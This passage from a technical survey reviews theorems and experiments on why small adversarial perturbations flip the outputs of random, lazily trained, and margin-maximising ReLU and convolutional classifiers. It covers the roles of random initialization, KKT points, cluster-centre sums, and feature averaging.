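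Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional networks of any width. The argument is easiest for activations with s(−z) = −s(z). Rotating an input has the same effect as rotating the random weights of the first layer, which leaves their distribution unchanged. Negating the input negates the output, so the network assigns each class to half of all rotated copies of the input. In high dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any set that contains half of the space, so a small perturbation is usually enough to change the class. The proof neither gives a way to find this perturbation nor identifies its direction.

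Daniely and Mehalel supplied a method, a single gradient step, and used the three-part argument above to prove that it succeeds with probability at least 0.95. Their theorem covers smooth activations but not the ReLU, and it requires the number of channels (values per position) to shrink from layer to layer. Both convolutional results also need many channels at the input. A colour photograph has only three, and practical networks usually increase the number in the first layer, so neither theorem applies well to ordinary image classifiers.

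| Result | Network | Allowed width | Activation | Perturbation relative to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU | 1/√d, up to logarithms |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two-layer | Below exponential in d (smooth); about (log d)⁶ to exp(d^0.24) (ReLU) | Smooth or ReLU | Order 1/√d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, fixed depth | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | Order 1/√d |
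| Montanari and Wu | Two-layer and deeper | Any width that grows with d | Almost any continuous function | Slightly above 1/√d |
| Daniely | Convolutional | No upper limit | ReLU, or s(−z) = −s(z) | About 1/√c for c input channels, up to logarithms |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth | Channels shrink from layer to layer | Smooth | Order 1/√d |

### The gradient's direction before training

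Montanari and Wu also work out the distribution of the gradient. They split each starting weight vector into its component along the input x and the remainder, which are independent when the weights are Gaussian. A neuron's response at x, and hence whether it is active, depends only on the component along x, so the remainders are independent of which neurons are active. The gradient is therefore a Gaussian vector perpendicular to x, plus a component along x that is shorter by a factor of order √d. The perpendicular part is equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to x.

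The gradients of one network at different inputs are still related, because they are sums over overlapping sets of neurons. Bubeck and colleagues point out that, for the ReLU, a step along the sum of aⱼwⱼ over all neurons would also flip the sign of the output. This sum does not depend on x, so it gives a universal perturbation, meaning one that works on many inputs.

In a wide random ReLU network, the gradient at any input contains about half of the terms in the sum over all neurons and has a cosine of about 0.71 with that sum. For two perpendicular inputs, about a quarter of the neurons are active on both, and the gradients have a cosine of about 0.5, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated random directions when d = 1,000. A perturbation that works on many inputs is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything, whereas agreement between networks with independent starting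 weights is.

### Lazy training

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear in their inputs, which would make them fragile for the same reason as random ones. Wang and colleagues answered this for two-layer ReLU networks trained lazily, meaning that no weight vector moves more than C₀/√m from its starting value, for a constant C₀. If the width m is between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), then with high probability a single gradient step of order 1/√d flips the output at a given input of length 1.

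Because the theorem applies to any given input, it also limits accuracy under attack. The robust error is the fraction of inputs that a network misclassifies when an attacker can perturb each one by up to a fixed length. Wang and colleagues prove that this error is at least 0.9 for perturbations of order 1/√d, even if the network classifies unperturbed inputs well.

The proof adapts the argument for random weights. The small shifts change the output by at most C₀, so the output stays of order 1. The gradient still has length at least √d/4. Few neurons have preactivations close enough to zero for training or the attack to switch them, so the gradient still changes little over the step.

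The direction of the perturbation follows from a comparison of lengths. In this scaling, and with half of the neurons active, the two parts of the gradient have lengths

initial part: (1/√m) × √(m/2) × √d = √(d/2),

learned part: at most (1/√m) × m × C₀/√m = C₀.

The starting vectors point in unrelated directions, so the length of their sum grows only as the square root of the number of neurons. The bound on the learned part assumes the most favourable case, with every neuron active and all the shifts reinforcing one another. Even then, for d = 1,000 and C₀ = 1, the initial part has length 22.4 and the learned part at most 1. The learned part therefore accounts for at most about 0.2% of the squared length and tilts the gradient by less than 3 degrees.

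This comparison neglects neurons that training has switched on or off at x. Only neurons whose starting response was within C₀/√m of zero can switch, which is about 800 neurons in a network of a million with C₀ = 1. A standard bound on random matrices limits their combined effect on the gradient to about 1.7, whichever of them switch. These neurons and the learned part together can turn the gradient by at most about 7 degrees from its direction before training.

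The learned part can determine the predicted class even though it is so short, because the output of a ReLU network without biases is g(x)·x. The initial part is nearly perpendicular to x, so it contributes only about 0.7 to the output despite its length of 22.4. The learned part can point along x and contribute up to 1.

An attacker has little reason to use the learned part. Moving along it changes the output by order 1 per unit of length, so a perturbation in that direction would have to be about as long as the input. The initial part makes the short perturbation possible, and some solvable models remove this part by subtracting the starting function from the output. A single perturbation of a lazily trained network therefore contains almost no information about what the network has learned, although a large set of them may still contain information about the labels.

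Wang and colleagues tested their result on MNIST images of 0s and 1s and found thresholds of the form the theorem predicts. Attacks succeeded once the perturbation reached a length of about 5/√d, which is 0.18 for 784 pixels and inputs of length 1. The networks remained fragile while their weight vectors stayed within about 25/√m of their starting values.

These experiments matter because no width satisfies the theorem's conditions at ordinary values of d. Ignoring constants, the lower limit on width, d^2.4, exceeds the upper limit, exp(d^0.24), until d reaches about 3 million. The length comparison does not depend on these limits, but it shows only the gradient's direction, not that a step along it succeeds.

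### Data confined to a subspace

Part of the random initialization can also remain in a network whose weights have moved far from their starting values. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace, the components of the weight vectors orthogonal to it never change. In MNIST, for example, the weights on pixels that are black in every training image keep their initial values. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) showed that these unchanged components make a trained network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. This holds however far the weights move within the subspace and whatever features they learn there.

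They study ReLU networks with fixed output weights of +1/√m or −1/√m, starting weight vectors of length about 1, and inputs of length about √d. Let ℓ be the number of dimensions outside the subspace, and k the number of neurons active at an input in the subspace. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the component of the input gradient outside the subspace has a length of at least

√(kℓ/(2md)).

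If the data occupy 28 of 784 dimensions and half of the neurons are active, the bound is 0.49. For an output of 3, the first-order distance to the boundary is then at most about 6, while the input has length about 28. Outputs at the training examples closest to the boundary should not grow very large, because the logistic loss has almost no gradient once the network classifies every example confidently.

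Such a perturbation is undesirable because it moves the input away from all possible data, not towards examples of the other class. But it is not necessarily the steepest-ascent perturbation. The learned part of the gradient lies inside the subspace, and if it is longer than the random part outside, the steepest direction mostly follows it. The bound on the gradient therefore proves that a random direction of high sensitivity remains after training, but not that it is the most sensitive direction.

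A large gradient does not guarantee that the output changes sign, so Melamed and colleagues prove the sign change separately, using a slightly different direction. They add up the outside components of all the weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its output weight. The sum includes inactive neurons because the proof could not otherwise guarantee that they stay inactive during the step. This direction is the same for every input in the subspace, and only the required step length varies. When ℓ is a constant fraction of d, and a constant fraction of the neurons are active and push the output the right way, this length is proportional to the network's output.

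The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). In the example with 784 dimensions, this allows only three neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a technical limitation of the proof, and their experiments suggest that the effect is much more general.

Two changes to training weaken the effect. The first is to start with smaller weights. If each starting coordinate has standard deviation β, the gradient's component outside the subspace is at most β√(2kℓ/m). The usual choice is β = 1/√d, and reducing it to 1/(d√2) limits this component to 1/√d. When the output is of order 1, the first-order distance outside the subspace is of order √d, which is comparable to the length of the input.

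The other change is L2 regularisation, which acts here as weight decay. It multiplies the untouched components by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. With ηλ = 0.0001 and d = 784, it takes about 37,000 steps to reduce them as much as the smaller starting weights do, and ordinary training may stop long before that.

Melamed and colleagues first illustrated both remedies on two toy datasets, seven points on a line in the plane and 25 points on a plane in three dimensions. With ordinary training, the decision boundary passed close to the points in directions perpendicular to the line or plane containing them. Smaller starting weights or L2 regularisation moved it much further away. The data don't constrain the boundary in these directions, so its position depends on the starting weights and how much of them regularisation removes.

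They then trained three-layer networks on two larger data sets, one of random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and one of MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. They divided the starting weights of the first layer by various factors and attacked 200 points with projected gradient descent. Smaller starting weights increased the distance to the boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks outside the data subspace, but made almost no difference to attacks confined to the subspace. The unrestricted attacks on ordinary networks must therefore have relied substantially on the leftover random weights.

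Real images satisfy the assumption only approximately. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions capture 90% of the variance in MNIST, and 153 capture 95%. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input dimensions, the numbers are 98 and 216. The remaining variance is small but not zero, so training slowly changes the weights in most of the other directions too. How much of the random starting weights remain in those directions depends on how large they were and how long training lasts.

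### Is lazy training a realistic model?

Networks in practical use probably do not train lazily, so the theorem of Wang and colleagues may not apply to them. Chizat and colleagues give another reason for caution, which is that lazy training is not specific to neural networks. With suitable scaling, essentially any model with adjustable parameters trains lazily if its output starts close to zero. Melamed and colleagues raise a similar objection to the theorems on random weights, since trained networks are clearly not random and need not share the properties of random ones.

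Wang and colleagues present their theorem as evidence of a deficiency in the lazy regime, not as an explanation of fragility in all networks. This is a reasonable reply, because several proofs that gradient descent can fit its training data rely on the weights hardly moving, and the theorem shows that networks with this guarantee can be extremely fragile. But on this reading, the theorem is a criticism of a theoretical model and does not explain why practical networks are fragile.

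They also reply that the result extends beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the starting weights. Multiplying every weight vector of a ReLU network without biases by the same positive number does not change the sign of its output anywhere. The theorem therefore covers a cone of weight settings, including some very far from the start. This helps if training mainly makes the weight vectors longer, but not if it turns them towards directions in the data, which feature learning requires.

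The vectors also don't have to turn far, because small shifts in a shared direction can add up to more than much larger random vectors do. If half of the neurons are active and all the shifts reinforce one another, moving each neuron by C₀/√m gives a learned part of length C₀/2. This equals the length of the initial part when C₀ = √(2d), which is about 40 for 784 pixels. The threshold of 25 in the MNIST experiments is of the same order.

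## Theorems about the end of training: the perturbation is a sum of labelled examples or cluster centres

In lazy training, the random starting vectors dominate the input gradient. At the opposite extreme, gradient descent continues long after the network classifies every training example correctly. The weights then grow without limit, and the starting vectors' share of them shrinks toward zero. Theorems about this limit show how to construct a small adversarial perturbation from the training data alone.

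### Convergence to a KKT point

These theorems concern homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the trained weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is called the order. A two-layer ReLU network has order 2 if both layers are trained and order 1 if only the hidden layer is. The hidden neurons may have biases, but adding a bias to the output would make the network non-homogeneous.

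Let θ be the vector of all trained weights. Multiplying θ by a constant greater than 1 never changes a homogeneous network's predicted class. But once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling θ up this way makes the outputs larger and the loss smaller, so training can always lower the loss further by making θ longer. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied which direction θ takes as it grows.

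They use the normalised margin, which is the smallest value of yᵢ f(xᵢ) over the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L. They assume the logistic or exponential loss, and a total loss that at some point is low enough to guarantee that every example is correct. From then on, under gradient flow, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, the loss tends to zero and ‖θ‖ tends to infinity. If the direction of θ settles down, it is the direction of a KKT point of this problem:

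minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

This is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin, because weights in a direction with a larger normalised margin can have a smaller norm and still make every yᵢ f(xᵢ) at least 1. The KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions are first-order conditions for a constrained minimum. Every minimum of this problem satisfies them, but other points may too, so a KKT point need not be a global or even a local minimum.

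Lyu and Li did not prove that the direction converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that for homogeneous networks made of standard layers, the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction converges.

Neither theorem restricts the width or the starting weights, so even very wide networks can leave the lazy regime if training lasts long enough. Ji and Telgarsky illustrated this by training a network of 10,000 squared-ReLU neurons on simple synthetic data. Its outputs kept changing after it had classified every example correctly and did not end up close to those of the corresponding lazy model.

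### Each weight vector as a sum of training inputs

For a two-layer ReLU network, the KKT conditions give every hidden neuron the form

wⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ aⱼ s′ᵢⱼ xᵢ and bⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ aⱼ s′ᵢⱼ.

Here s′ᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active on example i and 0 otherwise, except that it can be any number from 0 to 1 when wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ = 0. The coefficient λᵢ is never negative, and it is zero unless example i lies on the margin, with yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1. If neuron j has a positive output weight, its weight vector wⱼ is therefore a weighted sum of inputs labelled +1 minus a weighted sum of inputs labelled −1, taken over the margin examples that activate it.

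The starting vector wⱼ(0) does not appear. Gradient flow never removes it, but its length stays fixed while the updates grow without limit, so its share of the direction shrinks to zero. The rest of the network also outgrows the random components outside a data subspace. The random start can still determine which KKT point training approaches.

Putting the weight vectors into the formula for the input gradient gives

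g(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ(x) yᵢ xᵢ, with cᵢ(x) = λᵢ Σⱼ aⱼ² s′ᵢⱼ s′ⱼ(x).

This has the same form as the learned part of the gradient, and the initial part vanishes in the limit. The formula does not determine how evenly the coefficients are spread. Example i contributes only if some neuron is active on both it and x, so the sum could include half of the training set or a single example.

### A perturbation made of labelled examples

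Vardi and colleagues apply the KKT conditions to n training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between any two of them, and let c be a lower bound on the share of each class. If n is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), they prove that every KKT point is fragile at every training example. The perturbation is

z = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with η > 0 and length O(√(d/(c²n))).

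Subtracting z from any example labelled +1 lowers the output from 1 to −1 or below, and adding z to any example labelled −1 raises it from −1 to 1 or above.

A robust network exists for the same examples, so this fragility is not inevitable given the data. In the robust network, each example has its own neuron, with a weight vector that points at the example and a bias negative enough to keep the neuron off for all the others. A short perturbation then affects only one neuron. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular, changing the label takes a perturbation longer than √d/4, regardless of the number of examples.

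In the fragility proof, the attacker subtracts z from an example xᵢ labelled +1. By the KKT formula, the weight vector of every neuron with a positive output weight is a sum of labelled inputs with nonnegative coefficients. Each of those labelled inputs has an inner product of at least d − np with Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, and the limit on n makes this bound positive. Subtracting z therefore cannot raise the response of any of these neurons.

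For neurons with negative output weights, the signs are reversed and subtracting z raises wⱼ·x + bⱼ. But many of these opposing neurons may be off at xᵢ, and this has no effect on the output until they switch on. The proof therefore divides the perturbation into two stages:

1. The attacker switches on the opposing neurons. The KKT conditions limit how far below zero any of them can be at xᵢ, so a multiple η₁ = (p + 1)/(d − np) of the signed sum is enough to bring all of them to at least zero.
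2. The attacker drives the opposing neurons. Every further increase in their responses lowers the output. Their combined coefficients cannot be small, because they must give the examples labelled −1 a margin of 1. This guarantees a minimum rate of change, and a second multiple η₂ lowers the output by 2.

### An example with perpendicular inputs

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the idea with d perpendicular inputs, each along its own coordinate axis. With d = 10,000, each input has length 100, and half have the label +1. A network with one neuron per example, wⱼ = xⱼ/d, aⱼ = yⱼ and no biases outputs exactly yᵢ on each example xᵢ.

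At xᵢ, every other neuron is exactly at its threshold. To lower the output, an attacker can add 4/d times the sum of the 5,000 inputs labelled −1. This perturbation shifts 5,000 coordinates by 0.04 each and has length 2√2 ≈ 2.83. Each opposing neuron's response rises by 0.0004, so together they lower the output by 2, from 1 to −1. The robust network for the same data withstands any perturbation of length up to at least 25.

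The local formula misses this attack. If the ReLU's derivative at zero is set to 0, the gradient at xᵢ contains only neuron i and has length 0.01. The first-order distance is then 1/0.01 = 100, which would mean erasing the whole input. A multi-step attack that starts from a slightly shifted input avoids this problem because even a tiny random shift switches on about half of the other neurons.

Fitting these data with one neuron per example also takes much larger weights than fitting them with two neurons, one along the sum of the inputs labelled +1 and the other along the sum of those labelled −1. In the table, each neuron's weights are rescaled to minimise ½‖θ‖² without changing its contribution to the output.

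| Network (d = n = 10,000) | ½‖θ‖² | Gradient length at a training input | First-order distance | Shortest perturbation that brings the output to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with biases (robust) | about 10,000 | 0.02 | 50 | 50 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.41 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Both networks without biases satisfy the KKT conditions of the problem without biases, but their values of ½‖θ‖² differ by a factor of about 70, so a KKT point can be far from the best solution. In the network with one neuron per class, the gradient at a training input is a sum of 5,000 examples, so the local formula does find a short perturbation. Whether it does so in a trained network therefore depends on whether individual neurons combine many inputs, which is called feature averaging.

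In this example, the networks with smaller weights are also more fragile. A large margin in the problem above means large outputs relative to the size of the weights, not a large distance between the inputs and the decision boundary. The two are equivalent for a linear classifier. Here, however, the robust network needs large biases to keep its neurons off, and the problem penalises large biases.

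Lyu and Li drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same convergence result. For ReLU networks, the normalised margin divided by a bound on how fast the output can change gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, longer training made networks noticeably more robust on both training and test images. The two findings are compatible because a network can become more robust than its own earlier states, the comparison Lyu and Li made, and still end far less robust than the most robust network available, the comparison Vardi and colleagues made.

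### The limit on the number of examples

The example has n = d, which exceeds the theorem's limit. For perpendicular inputs in 10,000 dimensions, the theorem allows at most 3,333 examples. With that many examples and classes of equal size, the values of η₁ and η₂ in the proof give a perturbation of length about 8.7, still well below the 25 that the robust network withstands.

The limit is much stricter for random inputs, whose inner products are typically about √d. When d is 10,000, it allows only about a dozen examples, and the proof's constants give a perturbation of length about 200, twice the length of the inputs. So for random data, the theorem describes only what happens as d becomes very large.

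Vardi and colleagues tested whether the effect goes beyond this limit. They drew inputs uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000, gave them random labels, and trained networks of 1,000 neurons. The number of examples ranged from d^0.5 to d^1.5, which is about 32 to 32,000 for d = 1,000. They counted an example as on the margin if its output was within 10% of the smallest output. They then took the signed sum of the margin examples as a direction and looked for the shortest perturbation along it that would change the label of all those examples.

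In every setting, this perturbation was much shorter than √d. With d^0.5 training examples, all the examples were on the margin, as the theorem predicts, and with more examples at least 92% were. One short perturbation changed the label of nearly the whole training set, even with many more examples than dimensions. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons, with n = d, had almost no effect on the perturbation's length. These results are good evidence that the limit on n comes from the proof rather than the networks.

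An extension of the theorem applies the same limit only to the examples that lie exactly on the margin, instead of to the whole training set. The training set can then be arbitrarily large and contain clusters, but the guarantee covers only the margin examples. Frei and colleagues object that it is unclear in advance when training will produce so few margin examples. Nearly all the examples in the experiments above were on the margin, so the extension does not explain those results.

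### Clusters and new test examples

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues does not settle whether the same thing happens when the labels follow a rule and the attacker perturbs new inputs. Frei and colleagues proved that it does for their clustered data, which has k nearly perpendicular centres μ_q and one label y_q per cluster. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ ≤ 1. The training set must have at least k(log d)² examples, enough to include every cluster with high probability.

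They prove that, with high probability over the training set, every KKT point classifies almost all new examples correctly, however wide the network is. But almost all new examples also change class under the perturbation

z = η Σ_q y_q μ_q, with length O(√(d/(c²k))),

where c is now a lower bound on the share of clusters with each label. As before, the attacker subtracts z from inputs labelled +1 and adds it to inputs labelled −1.

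A robust network exists here too, with one neuron per cluster. Each neuron has weight vector 4μ_q/d and bias −2, so it responds only to its own cluster. This network also classifies new examples correctly, and changing its decision takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. When the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is also more robust than the trained network, because changing its answer takes a perturbation of order √d.

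The linear classifier with weight vector (1/d) Σ_q y_q μ_q illustrates the source of the fragility. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, its output at each centre is ±1 and its gradient has length √(k/d), so a step of length √(d/k) reaches the decision boundary. This classifier is sensitive to all k centres at every input, whereas the robust network is sensitive only to the nearest one. Frei and colleagues show that a KKT network, though nonlinear, resembles the linear classifier in this respect. Its positive neurons together contain every positive centre in similar amounts, and the same holds for its negative neurons and the negative centres.

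This is a statement about sums over neurons. It does not determine whether each neuron contains many centres or only one.

The signed sum of centres is also a feature direction. Frei and colleagues prove that the sign of an example's inner product with it gives the correct label with high probability. The perturbation therefore reverses the sign of a quantity that predicts the class, but it barely moves the input towards any particular cluster of the other class. With d = 10,000 and 25 perpendicular centres, a step of length 20 is enough to bring the linear classifier's output to zero, while the centres are 141 apart.

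The theorem limits the number of clusters, severely so when the noise is large. With σ = 1, it requires d to be at least about 1.4 million, even for two perpendicular clusters. With much weaker noise, σ = 1/√d, it allows 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions. The difference in robustness is still modest with 26 clusters. Ignoring the noise, the step is about 20 for the linear classifier and 50 for the robust network, and the gap grows only as √k. The theorem's condition also makes the data linearly separable with high probability, so the theorem does not cover problems that require a nonlinear classifier. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters.

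Real images fit neither theorem well. Pixel values are never negative, so two unprocessed images usually have a large inner product even if they show different things.

### Why one perturbation works on many inputs and networks

Both theorems give a perturbation z that is universal except for its sign, which depends on the label. Because z contains a part of every labelled example or every cluster centre, it increases the responses of all the opposing neurons at once, whichever example the attacker starts from.

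The perturbation also transfers to separately trained networks. The formula for z contains no weights, so the same vector fools every network that reaches a KKT point, whatever its width or starting weights. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues requires the networks to share a training set, because z is a sum of that set's examples. The theorem of Frei and colleagues requires only a shared data distribution, so z also transfers between networks trained on different samples.

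Transfer is the better evidence that the perturbation comes from the data, since random networks have universal perturbations too.

Neither theorem proves that z is the steepest-ascent perturbation. Under the conditions of Vardi and colleagues, any nonzero gradient at a KKT point has a positive inner product with the signed sum of examples, but the angle between them may be large. For perpendicular inputs, the cosine of this angle is Σᵢ cᵢ/(√n ‖c(x)‖), where c(x) is the vector of coefficients cᵢ(x). It equals 1 if all the coefficients are equal and 1/√n if only one is nonzero. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the cosine at a training input is 0.71 for the network with one neuron per class and 0.01 for the network with one neuron per example. So the same perturbation can be effective against two networks even if their gradients at a given input have very different directions.

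### How long the limit takes

Gradient flow reaches a KKT point only after infinite time, and it approaches slowly. Lyu and Li prove that ‖θ‖ grows as (log t)^(1/L) with training time t. For a two-layer network with both layers training, L = 2, so doubling ‖θ‖ late in training means raising t to the fourth power, for example from 10⁴ to 10¹⁶. If the starting vectors still make up a substantial share of the weights when the network first fits its data, ordinary training will not remove them. Starting from small weights avoids much of this problem.

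Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, calculated the delay exactly for a very small network. It has one input coordinate, two neurons and fixed output weights:

f(x) = s(w₁x + b₁) − s(w₂x + b₂).

The training set consists of x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The most robust boundary is at x = 0, as far as possible from both examples, and gradient flow converges to a network with that boundary. This limit is robust, unlike those in the theorems above, but it is difficult to reach.

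Training eventually leaves each neuron active on only one of the two examples. The boundary is then at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

Each gradient step changes a neuron's weight and bias by amounts of equal size, so one combination of them never changes, and the numerator approaches a constant set by the random start. If the biases start at zero and the weights have the signs needed to classify both examples, this constant is (w₁(0) + w₂(0))/2. The denominator grows only as log t, so for almost all starting points the distance from the best boundary shrinks as 1/log t.

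With zero biases, the boundary starts in the best position. Early training moves it away because the two neurons update at different speeds, and later training brings it back slowly. If the weights start at 2.85 and −0.25 and the learning rate is 0.05, the update rules put the boundary about 0.1 away from the best position after a million steps. Halving this error would take more than 200 billion steps.

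Smorodinsky and colleagues also ran gradient descent from 10,000 random starts, of which 2,368 learned both examples. In most of these successful runs, the numerator nearly reached its final value within a few hundred thousand steps, so the slow growth of the denominator soon became the main limit on progress. The final numerator should have a magnitude of at least 1 in about 10% of successful runs. In those runs, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the best position requires a denominator of about 100, which takes on the order of e¹⁰⁰ steps.

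They argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because the same dynamics can arise in part of the network. This is plausible but not proved. An error of 0.1 in a distance of 1 is also a modest loss of robustness. The result matters more as a warning that training may only roughly approach the state the KKT formula describes. The example has a single input coordinate, so it cannot show how the leftover random part affects the direction of a perturbation.

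Experiments can get closer to the limit by raising the learning rate as the loss falls. Vardi and colleagues increased it by 10% every 100 steps and stopped only when the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. Given the convergence rate that Lyu and Li prove, reaching that loss at a fixed learning rate would take about 10²⁸ units of training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate). When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 with a fixed learning rate and 0.0012 with an increasing one. Networks trained in the usual way may therefore be much further from a KKT point than those in the experiments on the signed sum of examples.

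The formula can still be useful as an approximation. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses it to infer whether an example was in a network's training set, and reports that it works in practice for architectures the convergence theorems do not cover.

These results also depend on the training algorithm. Lyu and Li's theorem covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, and their version for finite steps requires a smooth network. Many networks are trained with other algorithms, such as Adam or Muon. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) analyses these using the same kind of margin problem, but with a general measure of the size of θ instead of Euclidean length. When that measure is not Euclidean, the KKT conditions no longer make each weight vector a plain sum of training inputs, so the proofs that the signed sum is an adversarial perturbation do not directly apply.

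## Analyses that follow gradient descent step by step: neurons learn averages and mixtures of features

The theorems about KKT points do not determine whether a neuron combines many cluster centres or represents only one. Other analyses follow the weights from random initialization through each gradient descent update. In some settings, every neuron learns the average of its class's cluster centres. In others, each neuron learns one feature plus a small mixture of all the others.

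### Why neurons of one sign learn the same average

Li and colleagues analyse a ReLU network trained on the cluster data described earlier, with k perpendicular centres of length √d. Half of the neurons have a positive output weight and half a negative one of the same size. They train only the hidden layer, starting from very small random weights.

One of their experiments uses ten clusters (five per class), 3,072 input dimensions, 1,000 examples and ten neurons with output weights of ±1/5. The starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.00001, so a neuron's response to a cluster centre starts at about 0.0006 in absolute value. The noise in each example is as long as its cluster centre, so each neuron is active on some examples from almost every cluster. The network's output starts close to zero, so |ℓ′| is about 1/2 for every example.

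With the experiment's learning rate of 0.001, the first update raises a positive neuron's response to a typical centre of the positive class by about 0.015 and lowers its response to a typical negative centre by the same amount. These changes are almost 30 times larger than the starting responses, so the neuron is now active on nearly every positive example and very few negative ones, regardless of its weight vector's initial direction.

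From then on, all the positive neurons receive nearly the same update, a sum of the positive examples weighted by |ℓ′|. This sum does not favour one centre for long, because examples in a cluster with a smaller margin have a larger |ℓ′|, so that cluster catches up. After 100 steps, the update rule gives a response of about 1.7 to each positive centre, so the inequalities from the first step hardly matter. The random start then makes up less than 1% of the weight vector's length.

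Li and colleagues prove that this pattern appears after a finite number of steps, from order 1/η up to about exp(√k), where η is the learning rate. With high probability, every neuron's weight vector is then close to

λ Σ_q μ_q/d,

where the sum runs over the centres of the class that matches the neuron's sign. The factor λ is the same for all neurons and grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Unlike the KKT theorems, this result does not need a network that already fits its training data, but it does need a very small start.

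The theorem also requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰ and n at least of order k⁷. For ten clusters, ignoring constants, that means about ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. Averaging appeared in the experiments at far smaller sizes, where each weight vector had nearly equal cosines with all five centres of its own class and much lower cosines with the other five.

The averaging persisted when Li and colleagues raised the number of examples to 50,000, when they halved or doubled the signal-to-noise ratio, and when the longest centre was more than twice as long as the shortest. But it depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights. With starting weights 100 times larger, a neuron's initial response to a centre is about 0.055, which exceeds the first update, so the neuron can stay off for much of its own class.

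### How far each kind of network is from the boundary

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, compare two classifiers on the same kind of data, scaled so that the centres have length 1. (Multiplying their distances by √d converts them to the units of Li and colleagues.) The averaging classifier has one neuron per class:

F(x) = s(Σ₊ μ_q·x) − s(Σ₋ μ_q·x),

where s is the ReLU and the two sums run over the positive and negative centres. Their attack direction is the signed sum of centres from the theorem of Frei and colleagues, rescaled to length 1:

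u = (Σ₊ μ_q − Σ₋ μ_q)/√k.

Suppose that the classes have equal numbers of clusters and the input is a positive centre, where F = 1. A step of length e against u lowers the first neuron's response by e√k/2 and raises the second's by the same amount. The output is therefore

1 − e√k,

which reaches zero at e = 1/√k. With 100 clusters, this is 0.1.

Here the steepest-ascent perturbation comes entirely from the learned averages. At a noisy positive input, the second neuron is on about half the time. If it is on, the gradient points exactly along u. If it is off, the gradient is the sum of the positive centres alone, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with u.

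The other classifier has one neuron per centre and raises each response to a power p of at least 2:

F⁽ᵖ⁾(x) = Σ₊ s(μ_q·x)ᵖ − Σ₋ s(μ_q·x)ᵖ.

It withstands perturbations up to a length of almost √2/2, or 0.707, which is half the distance between two centres. For example, with 100 clusters, p = 3 and a step of length 0.5 against u, each of the 50 opposing neurons receives a response of 0.05. The cubes of these responses add up to only 0.006, while the input's own neuron still contributes 0.95³, or 0.86. The attacker does better by moving straight towards a single centre of the other class, but still has to cover half the distance to it.

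The power matters as much as the weight vectors. With p = 1, the same 50 responses add up to 2.5, and a perturbation of length 0.14 can bring the output to zero. As in the earlier example with perpendicular inputs, one neuron per feature gives robustness only if the network also suppresses weak responses. The robust ReLU networks described earlier do this with negative biases.

### An activation function that favours single centres

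Min and Vidal also change what the neurons learn. Their polynomial ReLU replaces a neuron's output s(w·x) with

s(w·x)ᵖ/‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. A neuron therefore responds much less to inputs at a large angle to w.

When training starts from very small weights, the weight vectors turn before they grow. Let c_q be the cosine between a positive neuron's weight vector and a positive centre μ_q. If the training inputs are the centres themselves, each centre with a positive cosine pulls the neuron towards it with a strength proportional to

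p c_qᵖ⁻¹.

For the ordinary ReLU, p = 1 and all these pulls are equal, so the neuron drifts towards the average. With p = 3 and cosines of 0.2 and 0.1 to two centres, the first pull is four times as strong, though the first cosine is only twice as large. The ratio of the two cosines therefore keeps growing until the neuron points at the first centre. At p = 2 the ratio stays constant, so the neuron ends up pointing at a single centre only when p is greater than 2.

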